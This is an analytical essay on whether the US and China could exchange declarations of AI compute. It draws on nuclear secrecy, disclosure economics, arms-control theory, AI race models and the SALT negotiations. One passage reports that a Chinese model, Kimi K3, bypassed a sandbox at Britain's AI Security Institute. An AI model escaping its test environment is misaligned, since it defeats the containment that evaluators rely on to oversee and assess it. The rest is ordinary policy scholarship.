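Chinese strategists apply similar reasoning to nuclear weapons. In early 2025 China had about 600 warheads, by independent estimates, against some 3,700 in the American military stockpile. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese specialist in nuclear strategy, argued in *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013) that China's small force deterred attack because an enemy could not be sure of destroying all of it. Li Bin of Tsinghua University had defended secrecy about numbers on similar grounds a decade earlier. On this view, equal transparency favours the stronger side, because a state with thousands of warheads can publish its total and still expect enough of them to survive, while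 a state with only a few dozen that can reach its enemy would be helping that enemy plan a first strike.

Chinese diplomats argue at meetings on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that each state should choose its transparency measures voluntarily, in light of its own security, and that openness about intentions and policies matters more than openness about numbers. China mainly offers its promise, made in 1964, never to use nuclear weapons first. Western critics reply that nobody can verify a promise and that a government can drop it overnight, whereas a large arsenal takes years to build. China's rapid nuclear expansion since 2020 has strengthened their argument, because the secrecy that used to protect a small force now also hides how fast it is growing.

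Only part of this reasoning applies to AI compute. A hidden data centre can't be used to retaliate the way a hidden missile can, so doubt about China's chips does little to deter an attack. Ambiguity also wouldn't make Chinese companies buy fewer chips, since they need them to train models and serve customers. It helps China mainly against export controls. While Washington doesn't know which controls work, it will waste effort on some and neglect others. But American officials who cannot rule out a large Chinese stock of chips may respond by tightening all the controls.

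### When silence looks like bad news

Economists had reached a nearly opposite conclusion about secrecy in 1981. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, considered sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it at no cost, and who may stay silent but can't get away with lying. They showed that buyers should then assume that a silent seller's goods are of the worst quality.

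The same reasoning would apply to a state that wants to look strong. Suppose its rival considers stocks of one, two, three and four million H100-equivalents equally likely. If the state says nothing, the rival will assume the average, 2.5 million. A state with three or four million would do better to prove it. The rival will then assume that a silent state has one or two million, an average of 1.5 million, so a state with two million will also prove its stock. Only a state with one million has nothing to gain from proof, so the rival can infer that a silent state has one million.

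This process, known as unravelling, would also end the ambiguity that protected the unarmed state from attack. Armed states would show their weapons, so the strong state would know that any state that refused inspection was unarmed. Ambiguity lasts only if some armed states have reasons to refuse inspection too, such as fear of sanctions.

Unravelling also requires the rival to know whether the silent state wants to look stronger or weaker than it is. China might want to look strong to win customers or persuade Washington that export controls are futile. It might equally want to look weak, so that American companies feel less pressure to hurry or American officials see less danger in selling it chips. As long as both motives are plausible, Washington cannot tell whether a silent China has a large stock of compute or a small one.

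American silence would also be ambiguous because Washington may not have a reliable national figure to hide. It has had no general reporting rule for large clusters since January 2025. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that silence is weaker evidence when the silent party may lack the information.

Proving its stock must also do a state little harm. Suppose the harm were equivalent to appearing to own 600,000 fewer H100-equivalents. States with three or four million would still declare. But a state with two million would raise its apparent stock by only half a million by distinguishing itself from a state with one million, so it would stay quiet, and its rival could no longer tell which of the two it faced. Robert Verrecchia analysed this problem in 1983 for company accounts, where managers withhold news because competitors could use it.

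Much of the downside of proving a declaration about AI compute is that the proof exposes other information. A government would have to open its sites, records or supply contracts to prove its total, and so reveal the locations and chip types it wanted to protect. Baker and colleagues suggest that technology for checking confidential data without revealing them could also protect declarations of ownership, though many of the tools they describe don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them. Until such tools work, rivals may be unable to find a form of proof that both can accept, which would limit the agreements open to them.

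A state can prove that it has many chips much more easily than it can prove that it has few. An inspector can confirm that it has at least a million by counting them, but the count cannot rule out others hidden elsewhere. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared clusters as a separate task, for which governments might use whistleblowers, staff interviews and their intelligence services. Failing to offer proof is therefore more suspicious when a state claims a large stock than when it claims to have kept its stock small.

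### The Chinese call for Americans to disclose first

Soon after the September summit, Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, proposed that American companies take the lead in disclosure because many of the most advanced American models are closed to outside inspection. The Korean news outlet Newspim reported the proposal, crediting the South China Morning Post.

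Liu asked for information about AI risks, and the reported proposal doesn't mention chip counts. He wanted governments, companies and researchers to agree first on a common vocabulary: how much autonomy makes a system dangerous, which model behaviour counts as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training. He said the two countries didn't need to share core technology or model parameters. An American company could satisfy him by publishing its safety tests and incident reports without saying how many chips it owned or where they were.

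His proposal, like China's nuclear position, puts shared understanding before numbers. It would also place most of the burden on the American side. Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, while Anthropic and other leading American companies keep theirs closed. The Americans would therefore have more to reveal if both sides had to disclose information about their models, whereas declaring chips would expose China's shortage.

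However, open weights do not reveal every risk. NDTV reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed a sandbox (an isolated testing environment) at Britain's AI Security Institute. Chinese developers would therefore also have incidents to report if Washington accepted Liu's idea and asked for the same information in return.

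## When can unequal parties both gain from an exchange?

Two governments can both gain from exchanging declarations if the exchange is worth more to them together than the total harm they expect from what they reveal. If one of them would still lose, the other can pay it to take part. But no payment will help if one side would learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

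### Enough transparency, but not too much

Arms races are expensive, and rivals could in principle save the money by agreeing in advance on the settlement the race would lead to. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argued that rivals seldom do this because inspectors who check compliance also see unrelated things, such as how well a base is defended. Fear of cheating seemed to them an incomplete explanation, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors go wherever they like.

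Their model has one state that could arm and another that watches it. The observer offers a more generous settlement of their disputes as long as the other state does not arm. That state can take the offer and still invest in weapons secretly. It also chooses whether to open itself to monitoring. Openness makes the observer more likely to notice secret arming, but it also improves the observer's prospects in any war or arms race between them.

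An agreement therefore has to give the observer a high enough chance of detecting cheating to deter it, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It also has to reveal so little that the observer cannot gain by attacking or out-arming the state it watches, which they call the security requirement. Both requirements can be met only if the lowest chance of detection that deters cheating is no higher than the highest chance the observed state can safely allow.

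An example with invented numbers shows where the lower limit comes from. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs 1 unit a year and has a one-in-ten chance each year of succeeding, which would leave the state 100 units better off than having no agreement. The expected gain is 10 minus the cost of 1, or 9. Suppose also that the rewards for complying are worth 20. The state forfeits them if the programme succeeds, because the new weapons soon become known, or if it fails and the observer detects it. At a detection rate of 39%, the chance of forfeiting the rewards is about 45%, so the expected loss is also about 9. Below that rate, the state expects to gain more by cheating than by complying. If the observer would start to prefer an attack only at 60%, any level of openness between 39 and 60% would deter cheating without prompting an attack. If the observer would start to prefer an attack at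 30%, no level of openness would achieve both.

Sometimes a state's own satellites and spies provide the minimum transparency that a deal requires. In such cases, Coe and Vaynman expect a "closed" deal, one without inspections, and they count the first Soviet-American agreement on strategic arms as an example. They also found that if transparency revealed nothing beyond compliance, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. In an online appendix, they showed that their main results still hold when both states can arm, which is closer to the case of two governments exchanging declarations.

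The argument has been tested on three historical settings, including the period between the world wars. The great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open dockyards where spies could count them. They failed to limit armies and air forces, where limits would have required inspections. Britain was among the governments that refused inspections. Like a laggard whose main secret is its own weakness, it wanted to hide that its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. Inspections would have revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

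Coe and Vaynman, relying on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors to protect himself, not to deter Iran. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and visits to his palaces would have shown how his guards protected him. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it was hiding something.

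Negotiators of the 1987 treaty that eliminated Soviet and American intermediate-range missiles managed to ease the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets. American officials first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that they could not accept these at their own sites. They later proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type but revealed no technical details of the others. Inspectors could miss some violations under this plan, but both governments thought it good enough.

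The cases are good evidence that the trade-off is real, since officials described it in their own documents. They are weaker evidence that it usually decides the outcome, because the three settings were chosen for the study and a government that opposes inspections for other reasons can always cite security.

### Where compute fits

A declaration is a form of openness in this theory, since Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports among the ways a state can help its observer. They warn that these reports may let the observer infer more than the state intended. For example, a count of Chinese chips might reveal a factory's yield.

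A state can cheat on a declaration by leaving chips out. If the agreement doesn't limit its total, the state gains little military advantage from hiding chips it could have bought openly, so a fairly low detection rate might be enough to keep it honest. But an agreement without a limit also achieves less. In Coe and Vaynman's model, states gain by avoiding the costs of arming and fighting, and a declaration reduces neither cost unless it changes what governments decide to build.

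In their view, monitoring has to be more intrusive when the thing monitored is small, quick to produce or deploy, spread over many sites or hard to tell from civilian equipment. Monitoring can be less intrusive for the largest AI data centres, because they are few, slow to build and visible to satellites. Individual chips would need more intrusive monitoring, because smugglers have moved them in large numbers and the same chip can serve an army or an online shop. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes how states want to curb military competition in such technology without giving up its valuable civilian uses. A declaration avoids that choice because it limits neither military nor civilian use.

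The danger of openness also depends on what else an inspector would find at the site. Coe and Vaynman contrast a country with a free press, where civilian firms own the relevant sites, with one where the government is secretive and the military runs the sites. Commercial data centres in the United States resemble the first case. Chinese sites are harder to classify because their ownership is mixed and the government controls much more of the information around them. Military clusters in either country fit the second case, so a declaration limited to state-owned compute would be the hardest kind to check safely, per chip.

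### Paying the side that would lose

Coe and Vaynman's conclusions depend on whether an agreement creates a surplus, not on how the parties divide it. When the parties are unequal, the division can still determine whether both sign, as an example with invented units shows.

Suppose the leader gains 10 from an exchange of declarations and loses 3 from exposure, while the laggard gains 5 and loses 7. Overall, the leader gains 7 and the laggard loses 2, so the laggard refuses to exchange without payment, even though their combined gain would be 5. If the leader pays the laggard between 2 and 7, both gain. A payment of 4.5 splits the surplus evenly, leaving each with 2.5.

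The laggard may instead have to pay the leader. If the declaration had to list military clusters, the leader's exposure might rise to 11, and if satellites had already found most Chinese sites, the laggard's might fall to 2. With both changes, the leader would lose 1 and the laggard would gain 3, so for both to gain, the laggard would have to pay the leader between 1 and 3.

| Invented case | Leader's gain less exposure | Laggard's gain less exposure | Joint surplus | Payment that makes both willing |
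|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 − 3 = 7 | 5 − 7 = −2 | 5 | Leader pays 2 to 7 |
| Leader more exposed, laggard less | 10 − 11 = −1 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 2 | Laggard pays 1 to 3 |
| Laggard far more exposed | 10 − 3 = 7 | 5 − 13 = −8 | −1 | None exists |
| Less detailed declaration | 6 − 1 = 5 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 6 | None needed |

In the last row, the two governments exchange only national totals. Both learn less, but their exposure falls more than their gains do, and the laggard accepts without payment. Negotiators may therefore do better by changing what the parties declare than by arguing over compensation, much as the missile negotiators did with their sensor.

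Part of one side's gain may be the other's loss. If Washington gains 5 by using a Chinese declaration to close gaps in its export controls, and Beijing loses 5, a payment from Washington to Beijing could at best leave both where they started. The surplus has to come from something that benefits at least one side without hurting the other as much, such as avoiding a costly expansion based on an overestimate of the rival.

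According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Stafford and Trager used a model in 2022 to show that the leader in a technology race can have reason to share some of its technology if the laggard leaves the race in return, provided the two are not too close in capability. Leaving a race is a far larger concession than declaring chips, so a leader would presumably offer less for a declaration.

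### What a payment cannot fix

A government that pays for its rival's declaration can stop paying once it has read it, when the rival can no longer take it back. Suppose the leader promises 4.5 in three yearly payments of 1.5 and stops after the first. The laggard ends up with 5 − 7 + 1.5, a loss of 0.5, so it would have done better to refuse. A laggard that foresees this will refuse, even though both sides would gain if the leader kept its word. This is a commitment problem, in which the parties know of a bargain that would benefit them both but one of them cannot make a believable promise to carry it out.

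Paying everything in advance shifts the risk to the leader, because the laggard could take the money and hand over an incomplete list. A larger payment can also make the leader less reliable, since it saves more by stopping payment. Similarly, in Coe and Vaynman's model, the observer breaks off a deal that requires it to give away more than the deal is worth.

Chip totals go out of date quickly, so the leader might keep offering something in return for next year's figures. The locations of data centres stay useful for much longer, so a laggard that has declared them has little left to withhold. Governments could make the exchange in instalments, but that helps only with information they can reveal bit by bit.

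The leader would also have trouble credibly promising not to use what it learns. It could pay every instalment on time and still tighten its export controls or add the sites to a list of targets. A payment can compensate for harm the laggard can estimate beforehand, but it could hardly compensate for an attack.

Even when promises are reliable, bargaining over the terms may prevent or delay an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* credits Thomas Schelling with the insight that adversaries must weigh the shared benefits of cooperation against each side's wish for the best possible terms. James Fearon developed this point in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). He argued that governments that expect to deal with each other for a long time find it easier to keep an agreement, because a government that cheated would lose many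 years of benefits. But they also bargain harder beforehand, because they will have to live with the terms for just as long.

Suppose the surplus of 5 recurs every year, and an even split would give each side 2.5. A government that thinks it can get 4.5 a year by refusing for one year gives up 2.5 now and gains an extra 2 in every later year. If the arrangement will last only two years, the government should sign at once. If it will last ten, the government loses 2.5 in the first year by waiting and gains 18 over the other nine. When both governments reason this way, both wait, and neither gets anything in the meantime.

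The laggard also has a reason to exaggerate how much it would lose from exposure. If it claims a loss of 11 rather than 7, the smallest payment it appears to need rises from 2 to 6. The leader cannot easily check the claim, because it would have to see the information the laggard wants to protect.

### Does knowing the gap make a race safer?

The example assumes that both sides benefit from learning more about each other. Whether they do depends partly on how they behave afterwards, especially whether they take more risks with safety.

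*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is random, with every value between zero and a maximum equally likely, and the team decides how much performance to sacrifice for safety. The team with the best remaining performance always wins, and the less safety it chose, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. The model covers three situations, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates: the teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman described it as surprising that information increases the danger.

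*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives how two states behave in this model when each knows the other's capability. Their behaviour depends on the capability gap and on their enmity, the share of the prize's value that a state loses if its rival wins safely. With an enmity of 0.9, a rival's safe victory still gives the loser 0.1 of the prize's value. Suppose the leader builds a system with a 50% chance of avoiding disaster. Losing is then worth only 0.05 to the laggard, so it would accept a risk of disaster of up to 95% to win. The leader has to match the performance the laggard would achieve by cutting safety that far.

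As a result, the leader's chance of avoiding disaster equals the capability gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. One unit of capability is what a state would have to sacrifice to be completely safe. With an enmity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.45, the leader's chance is 50%. If the gap is only 0.09, it is 10%. At a gap of 0.9 or more, the leader can choose to be completely safe. Two states therefore become very dangerous if they discover they are almost level, while a leader that knows it is far ahead can slow down.

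Emery-Xu and colleagues then dropped the assumption that the better performer always wins. The weaker performer's chance of winning shrinks as the race becomes more "decisive", meaning that a small lead in performance matters more. As before, two states draw their capabilities at random and give up performance for safety, and only the winner deploys the technology. Both states get a payoff of zero if a disaster occurs.

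Emery-Xu and colleagues (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2024) found that rivals run less risk when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, except when the race is highly decisive. In the case they plotted, public information becomes more dangerous than private information at a decisiveness of 6. At that level, a state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95%. If performance decides the race with certainty, public information is more dangerous only if the range of possible capabilities is also wide enough. Risk is never higher when states don't know even their own capability than when each knows only its own, and that case may be the safest of the three.

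Their historical examples show both effects. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles, and Washington rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had four. Better information might have slowed that race. By contrast, Washington learned from the launch of Sputnik in 1957 that a close rival was slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower began to treat a satellite programme that had been a low priority as urgent. The examples illustrate the model but do not test it.

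A declaration of compute would give governments information only about hardware, while capability in these models covers everything that helps a state win. Even if the declarations confirmed a wide gap in chips, the two countries might still have AI systems of similar quality and race as close rivals. The theory also treats each state's capability as fixed, so in the models a laggard cannot respond to a declared gap by buying more chips.

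Laggards may also be less cautious than the theory predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led to unsafe development in a repeated laboratory race game. Players in that game bore the risks they took, whereas a disaster in the theoretical models hurts everyone, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that a laggard will relax once it knows how far behind it is.

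Openness looks better when rivals are trying to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. When that risk is moderate, the firms may settle into either racing or restraint. Restraint is harder to sustain if they can hide new capabilities for a fixed time, because a firm that abandons restraint can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

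The two lines of work are compatible because they model different situations. In the older models, each state chooses its safety level once, so information can affect only that choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms keep watching each other and can respond, so information also deters. Regular declarations would fit this model better than a single exchange would.

### Compute and the time left to respond

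In the November preprint *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) applies this idea to a pause in AI development. The example follows an AI Futures Project proposal that the United States and China stop improving their most advanced systems, declare their compute and let inspectors count chips. Gan asks how much time the leader would have to discover and respond to a secret programme by the follower.

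In Gan's model, a follower makes progress through its own research and by learning from the leader. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has paused, because it has less and less left to copy as it gets closer. The same follower would need only 4.4 months if it had as much compute as the leader, even though Gan assumes in this case that it learns nothing from the leader. With some copying, it would catch up even sooner.

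The monitoring needed to find a hidden programme is inversely proportional to the time the leader has before the follower could catch up, so a follower with equal compute requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In the 12-month case, monitors need only a 32% chance of finding the programme in time, because the follower would lose a lot if caught. In the example, both countries refuse to pay for the necessary monitoring if the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months. A pause between countries with equal compute could therefore begin only if monitoring became cheaper, and halving the assumed cost would be enough.

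Giving a laggard chips might persuade it to declare its stock, but could also make a later pause harder to enforce. The counting rule also matters in Gan's formula for a follower that learns nothing from the leader. With the same six-month lag, the formula gives about 8.7 months to catch up at a compute ratio of 5 to 1 and 12.8 months at 14 to 1, two of the ratios that analysts have estimated for China and the United States.

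The follower's catch-up time also shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding chips. In the main example, it falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. From about the nineteenth month, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. Declarations would have to be frequent to be useful, because a total declared in the first month would greatly understate what a secret programme could do in the twentieth.

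Gan's calibration is illustrative. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and Gan chose the values that the two governments place on winning, survival and monitoring. In the main example, the follower does research as if it had only 1.7% of the leader's compute. Every foreign estimate puts China's share higher, so its real catch-up time could be shorter, unless its researchers get much less out of their chips.

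The model also leaves out the harm to a country's security from what inspectors learn, although it includes the resources that monitoring uses. That harm is central to Coe and Vaynman's theory. Two countries might have the resources for 2.7 times as much monitoring and still reject it because it would reveal too much.

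## How did the SALT negotiators trade unequal forces?

The United States and the Soviet Union bargained over unequal nuclear forces in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) from 1969 to 1979. In 1972 they accepted unequal numbers of missiles, because each side had advantages that the missile counts left out. Many in Congress disliked that bargain, so the negotiators moved to equal totals at Vladivostok in 1974 and in the SALT II treaty of 1979. Equal totals were easier to defend in Washington, but most of the differences between the two forces remained.

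The forces differed in kind as well as in number. The American force was split roughly equally among land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and bombers, according to American Diplomacy's *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (1996). The Soviets relied much more on land-based missiles, some far larger than any American one. The Americans led in MIRVs, missiles whose several warheads can each hit a different target. The negotiators had no common unit, like the H100-equivalent for AI chips, for comparing bombers with missiles. In 1972 they simply counted launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that hold the missiles.

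### The unequal ceilings of 1972

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty set equal limits on missile defences. The Interim Agreement froze offensive missile launchers for five years while talks on a fuller treaty continued.

In the Interim Agreement, each government promises not to start building additional fixed launchers for land-based missiles after 1 July 1972, but the text does not state how many either side had (Federation of American Scientists, *Interim Agreement*, 1972). According to the official American commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), the United States had 1,054 launchers, all operational, and the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,618, including those under construction. Washington had to estimate the Soviet figure because Moscow did not yet give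 out numbers for its own forces.

A protocol set explicit ceilings on submarine launchers. The United States could go from 656 to 710, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, but only by dismantling an older launcher for each one added. The Americans could thus swap 54 old land-based missiles for 54 submarine-based ones. These swaps changed the mix of each force but kept its total at 1,710 launchers for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union.

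| Missile launchers under the Interim Agreement | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| On land, operational or under construction in 1972 | 1,054 | 1,618 (estimate) |
| At sea, base level | 656 | 740 |
| At sea, ceiling after replacements | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |
| Land and sea together, with or without replacements | 1,710 | 2,358 |

The agreement left out the weapons in which the United States was ahead. The Americans had roughly 450 long-range bombers and the Soviets about 140. Counting them reduces the Soviet lead from about 1.4:1 to less than 1.2:1. The United States had also been installing MIRVs since 1970, before the Soviets had tested any, and it had more than twice as many warheads in all. It also had forward-based systems, which were nuclear-capable aircraft and missiles in or near Europe and Asia that could reach Soviet territory.

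The administration also argued that only the Soviets were adding launchers. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), American briefing notes from that May, put Soviet production at eight or nine missile submarines a year. At that rate the Soviet Union could have had 80 to 85 modern submarines with more than 1,000 missiles in five years, and the agreement limited it to 62 submarines and 950 missiles. The next American submarine could not be ready before 1978, so on this view Washington had given up nothing it could have built in those five years.

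Critics objected to the supporters' baseline. An analysis republished by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) pointed out that supporters compared the ceilings with what the Soviets might have built without an agreement, and purposely ignored the levels when the talks began in November 1969. At that time the two sides had roughly equal numbers of land-based missiles, and the United States had several times as many sea-based missiles as the Soviets. The supporters' case depended on a forecast, and the briefing notes conceded that the Soviets might not have intended to build more land-based missiles.

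### The Jackson amendment

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state and a specialist in military affairs, led the opposition to unequal numbers. The Congressional Record (1972) for 11 August reprints a Baltimore Sun editorial about his dispute with the administration. Officials had told congressional committees that American leads in warheads, bombers, overseas bases and technology made up for the missing launchers. Jackson replied that "you cannot freeze technology" and that in a permanent treaty technology could not substitute for numbers. (The newspaper gave the Soviet total as 2,130 launchers, which doesn't match the official figures.)

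Jackson's amendment to the resolution approving the Interim Agreement asked the president to seek a future treaty that would "not limit the United States to levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior to" the Soviet limits. The amendment did not change the 1972 agreement. According to Arms Control Wonk (2009), Jackson knew that he could not defeat the agreement, which only two senators opposed. He wanted more leverage for the next round of talks and a standard by which he could later judge and criticise the result.

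The Senate adopted the amendment by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September (Voteview, *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*, 1972), and the House accepted the amended resolution eleven days later by 308 to 4. The administration supported Jackson's text after he dropped a harsher proposal to threaten an end to the agreement if the Soviets carried out a huge build-up.

Supporters of the Interim Agreement also had to satisfy the armed forces. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1972, discussed the agreement in a film against SALT II, the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979). He said that the imbalance had deeply concerned him, but that he supported the agreement because Nixon had firmly committed himself to modernising American forces. In August 1972 a Pentagon spokesman said openly that the department was recommending technological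 superiority because the agreements ruled out superiority in numbers. The unequal ceilings therefore came with new American weapons programmes.

Jackson's warning about technology was partly right. The Soviets tested MIRVs in 1973 and began to deploy them soon afterwards, so one of the main advantages that had justified the unequal ceilings started to shrink within the agreement's five years. But his amendment did not say what should be equal, though the word "intercontinental" excluded most forward-based systems, as Washington wanted. A treaty could give both sides the same number of launchers, warheads or tonnes of payload, and which side benefited would depend on the measure chosen. Launchers were the easiest of the three to count, and a senator could tell at a glance whether the two totals matched.

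### Equal totals at Vladivostok

President Ford met Brezhnev near Vladivostok on 23 November 1974. The American record of their talk, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, shows that politics in Washington strongly shaped the result.

The two governments had been discussing staggered totals that now included bombers. Until the end of 1983, the Soviet Union would have 2,400 launchers and bombers and the United States 2,200, but the United States would have more missiles with MIRVs. Both differences would disappear by 1985. Brezhnev asked whether they could keep the differences for the whole period instead. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger answered that he would personally prefer that from the standpoint of American strategy. The last 200 American weapons would be old B-52 bombers and Polaris submarines, kept only to reach the total.

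Ford agreed with Kissinger on substance but said he could not persuade Congress or the public to accept unequal numbers. He added that his opponents would use the numbers against him, and that the next election might bring in a government less committed to good relations with Moscow. Kissinger was bargaining, so he had a reason to make 200 extra weapons sound harmless. But Ford had more to lose by admitting in front of Brezhnev that the unequal proposal made sense.

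After a break, Brezhnev proposed 2,400 launchers and bombers for each side, of which 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs. Either side could reach these ceilings at any time until 1985. He thought both leaders could easily explain such figures to their people. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, called giving up the 200-launcher advantage "an enormous concession". An official American history of the summits, held in the Reagan Library, also credits Moscow with significant concessions and notes that the accord gave Congress and the Defense Department the equal totals they had demanded.

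The equal MIRV ceiling was a concession by the United States, which was ahead. Kissinger told Brezhnev that any agreement would let the Soviet Union catch up and that Americans would criticise it for that reason. The ceiling also ignored how many warheads each missile carried. Kissinger said the United States did not care whether the number was 3 or 23. Two forces of 1,320 missiles could therefore count as equal even if one had three warheads per missile, or 3,960 in total, and the other had ten per missile, or 13,200.

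### Forward-based systems and allied forces

According to Russian Life's *SALT I Treaty* (2007), Soviet negotiators wanted from the start to define as strategic any weapon that could reach the other side's territory. This would have included American aircraft in Europe and on carriers, but not the Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe, which could not reach the United States. The Americans wanted to count only intercontinental weapons. They argued that their forward-based systems protected allies against those Soviet missiles, and that trading these systems away would damage the alliance.

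Moscow had a similar complaint about Britain and France, which also had missile submarines. On 17 May 1972 the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, stated that the United States and its NATO allies together could have up to 50 modern submarines with 800 launchers. The American share was 41 submarines and 656 launchers, which left the allies 9 submarines and 144 launchers, enough for Britain's four submarines and five French ones with 16 missiles each. If the allies built more, Semenov said, the Soviet Union would have the right to match them. He also wanted the United States to close its submarine bases abroad, which shortened American submarines' trips to their patrol areas.

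His American counterpart, Gerard Smith, rejected the whole argument on 24 May, and both men repeated their positions on the day of signature. The agreement still gave the Soviets 18 more submarines than the Americans. Moscow saw this as partial compensation for the allied submarines and the foreign bases. Washington had accepted the difference because the Soviets were building submarines so quickly, and it did not accept that it owed compensation for its allies or bases. The two governments agreed on the numbers but not on the reason for them, and they had to argue about the reason again in the next round.

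Equal totals made the Soviet complaint stronger, because the Soviets would no longer have extra launchers to offset the weapons left out of the count. Gromyko told Ford that Soviet leaders would face questions at home about American bases, British and French weapons and the nuclear-armed fleet in the Mediterranean. In reply, Ford offered to give up the submarine base at Rota in Spain after 1983. He was giving up less than it seemed, because the longer range of the new Trident missile would reduce the need for foreign bases. Brezhnev welcomed the offer, and the Soviets accepted equal totals that left out the forward-based systems.

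SALT II also left out the British and French forces. The treaty barred each side from getting around its limits through another state, but Washington assured its allies that this would not interfere with existing nuclear cooperation. Moscow had set the issue aside without conceding the principle, and it raised the British and French missiles again in the 1980s talks on weapons in Europe.

### Throw-weight and heavy missiles

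Throw-weight is the total payload a missile force can deliver. The largest Soviet missile of the later 1970s, the SS-18, could carry about eight tonnes, and the American Minuteman III about one. A larger payload allows more or bigger warheads, so American officials feared that MIRVs would turn the Soviet lead in payload into a lead in warheads. The Soviets replied that they had designed their force differently and that each side should be free to choose its own mix.

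In the Interim Agreement, both sides promised not to convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones. But the Soviets would not agree on a definition of a heavy missile, so the Americans declared unilaterally that they would treat any missile with a volume significantly greater than that of the largest existing light missile as heavy. The two sides did agree not to increase the dimensions of silos by more than 10 to 15%, but this still allowed a large increase in volume, since a silo that is 15% wider and 15% deeper has about 52% more space.

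The Soviets later replaced many of their light missiles with the SS-19, which carried roughly three times the payload. American critics called this a breach, but the Soviets had never accepted the American definition. At Vladivostok, Brezhnev similarly accused the Americans of putting a 120-tonne missile into silos built for one of 35 tonnes. Kissinger denied that any American missile was heavy by Soviet standards. A Soviet general drew diagrams to show his own side how a larger missile could fit into an existing silo.

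In the 1974 *Letter From President Nixon to Senator Henry Jackson*, Nixon said he had told his negotiators to consider throw-weight when they set numerical levels. Ford suggested at Vladivostok that the two sides might base the whole agreement on it, and Brezhnev answered, "We tried but nothing came out of it." Equal throw-weight would have forced the Soviets to scrap many of their largest missiles or let the Americans build many more.

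Ford then proposed a trade. The United States would stop asking for a limit on heavy missiles with MIRVs (the two sides had discussed 180) if the Soviet Union agreed not to limit the weapons a bomber could carry. Brezhnev asked how anyone could count an aircraft with ten missiles as one weapon. Ford replied that heavy missiles with many warheads raised the same problem. Each was asking the other to count a bomber or missile as one weapon despite large differences in how much it could carry, and they adjourned without an agreement.

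SALT II capped both differences. The Soviet Union kept its 308 launchers for modern heavy missiles and the United States could build none, but each missile could carry no more than ten warheads. Moscow had refused President Carter's 1977 proposal to cut the heavy missiles to 150. For the United States, the treaty left room for at least 120 bombers with long-range cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that carry a warhead. A B-52 could carry up to 20 of them but counted once toward the treaty's limits. The treaty also finally defined a heavy missile, as any missile larger than the largest existing light one. That definition allowed the SS-19, which the Americans had hoped to prevent, because it was by then the largest light missile.

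### The Backfire bomber

After Vladivostok the negotiators disagreed about which weapons should count toward the 2,400 limit. According to a negotiating history from the Federation of American Scientists, the two main issues were cruise missiles and a new Soviet bomber that the West called the Backfire. American officials argued that the Backfire could reach the United States if it refuelled in the air or flew one way and landed in Cuba. Soviet officials described it as a medium-range aircraft for use in Europe, in Asia and at sea. American intelligence agencies disagreed among themselves about its range.

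The two sides had in effect swapped their positions on forward-based systems. The Soviets, who had wanted to count any weapon that could reach their territory, now insisted that their own medium-range bomber was not strategic. The Americans wanted to count that bomber because it might reach the United States, though they had refused to count their own medium-range aircraft near the Soviet Union.

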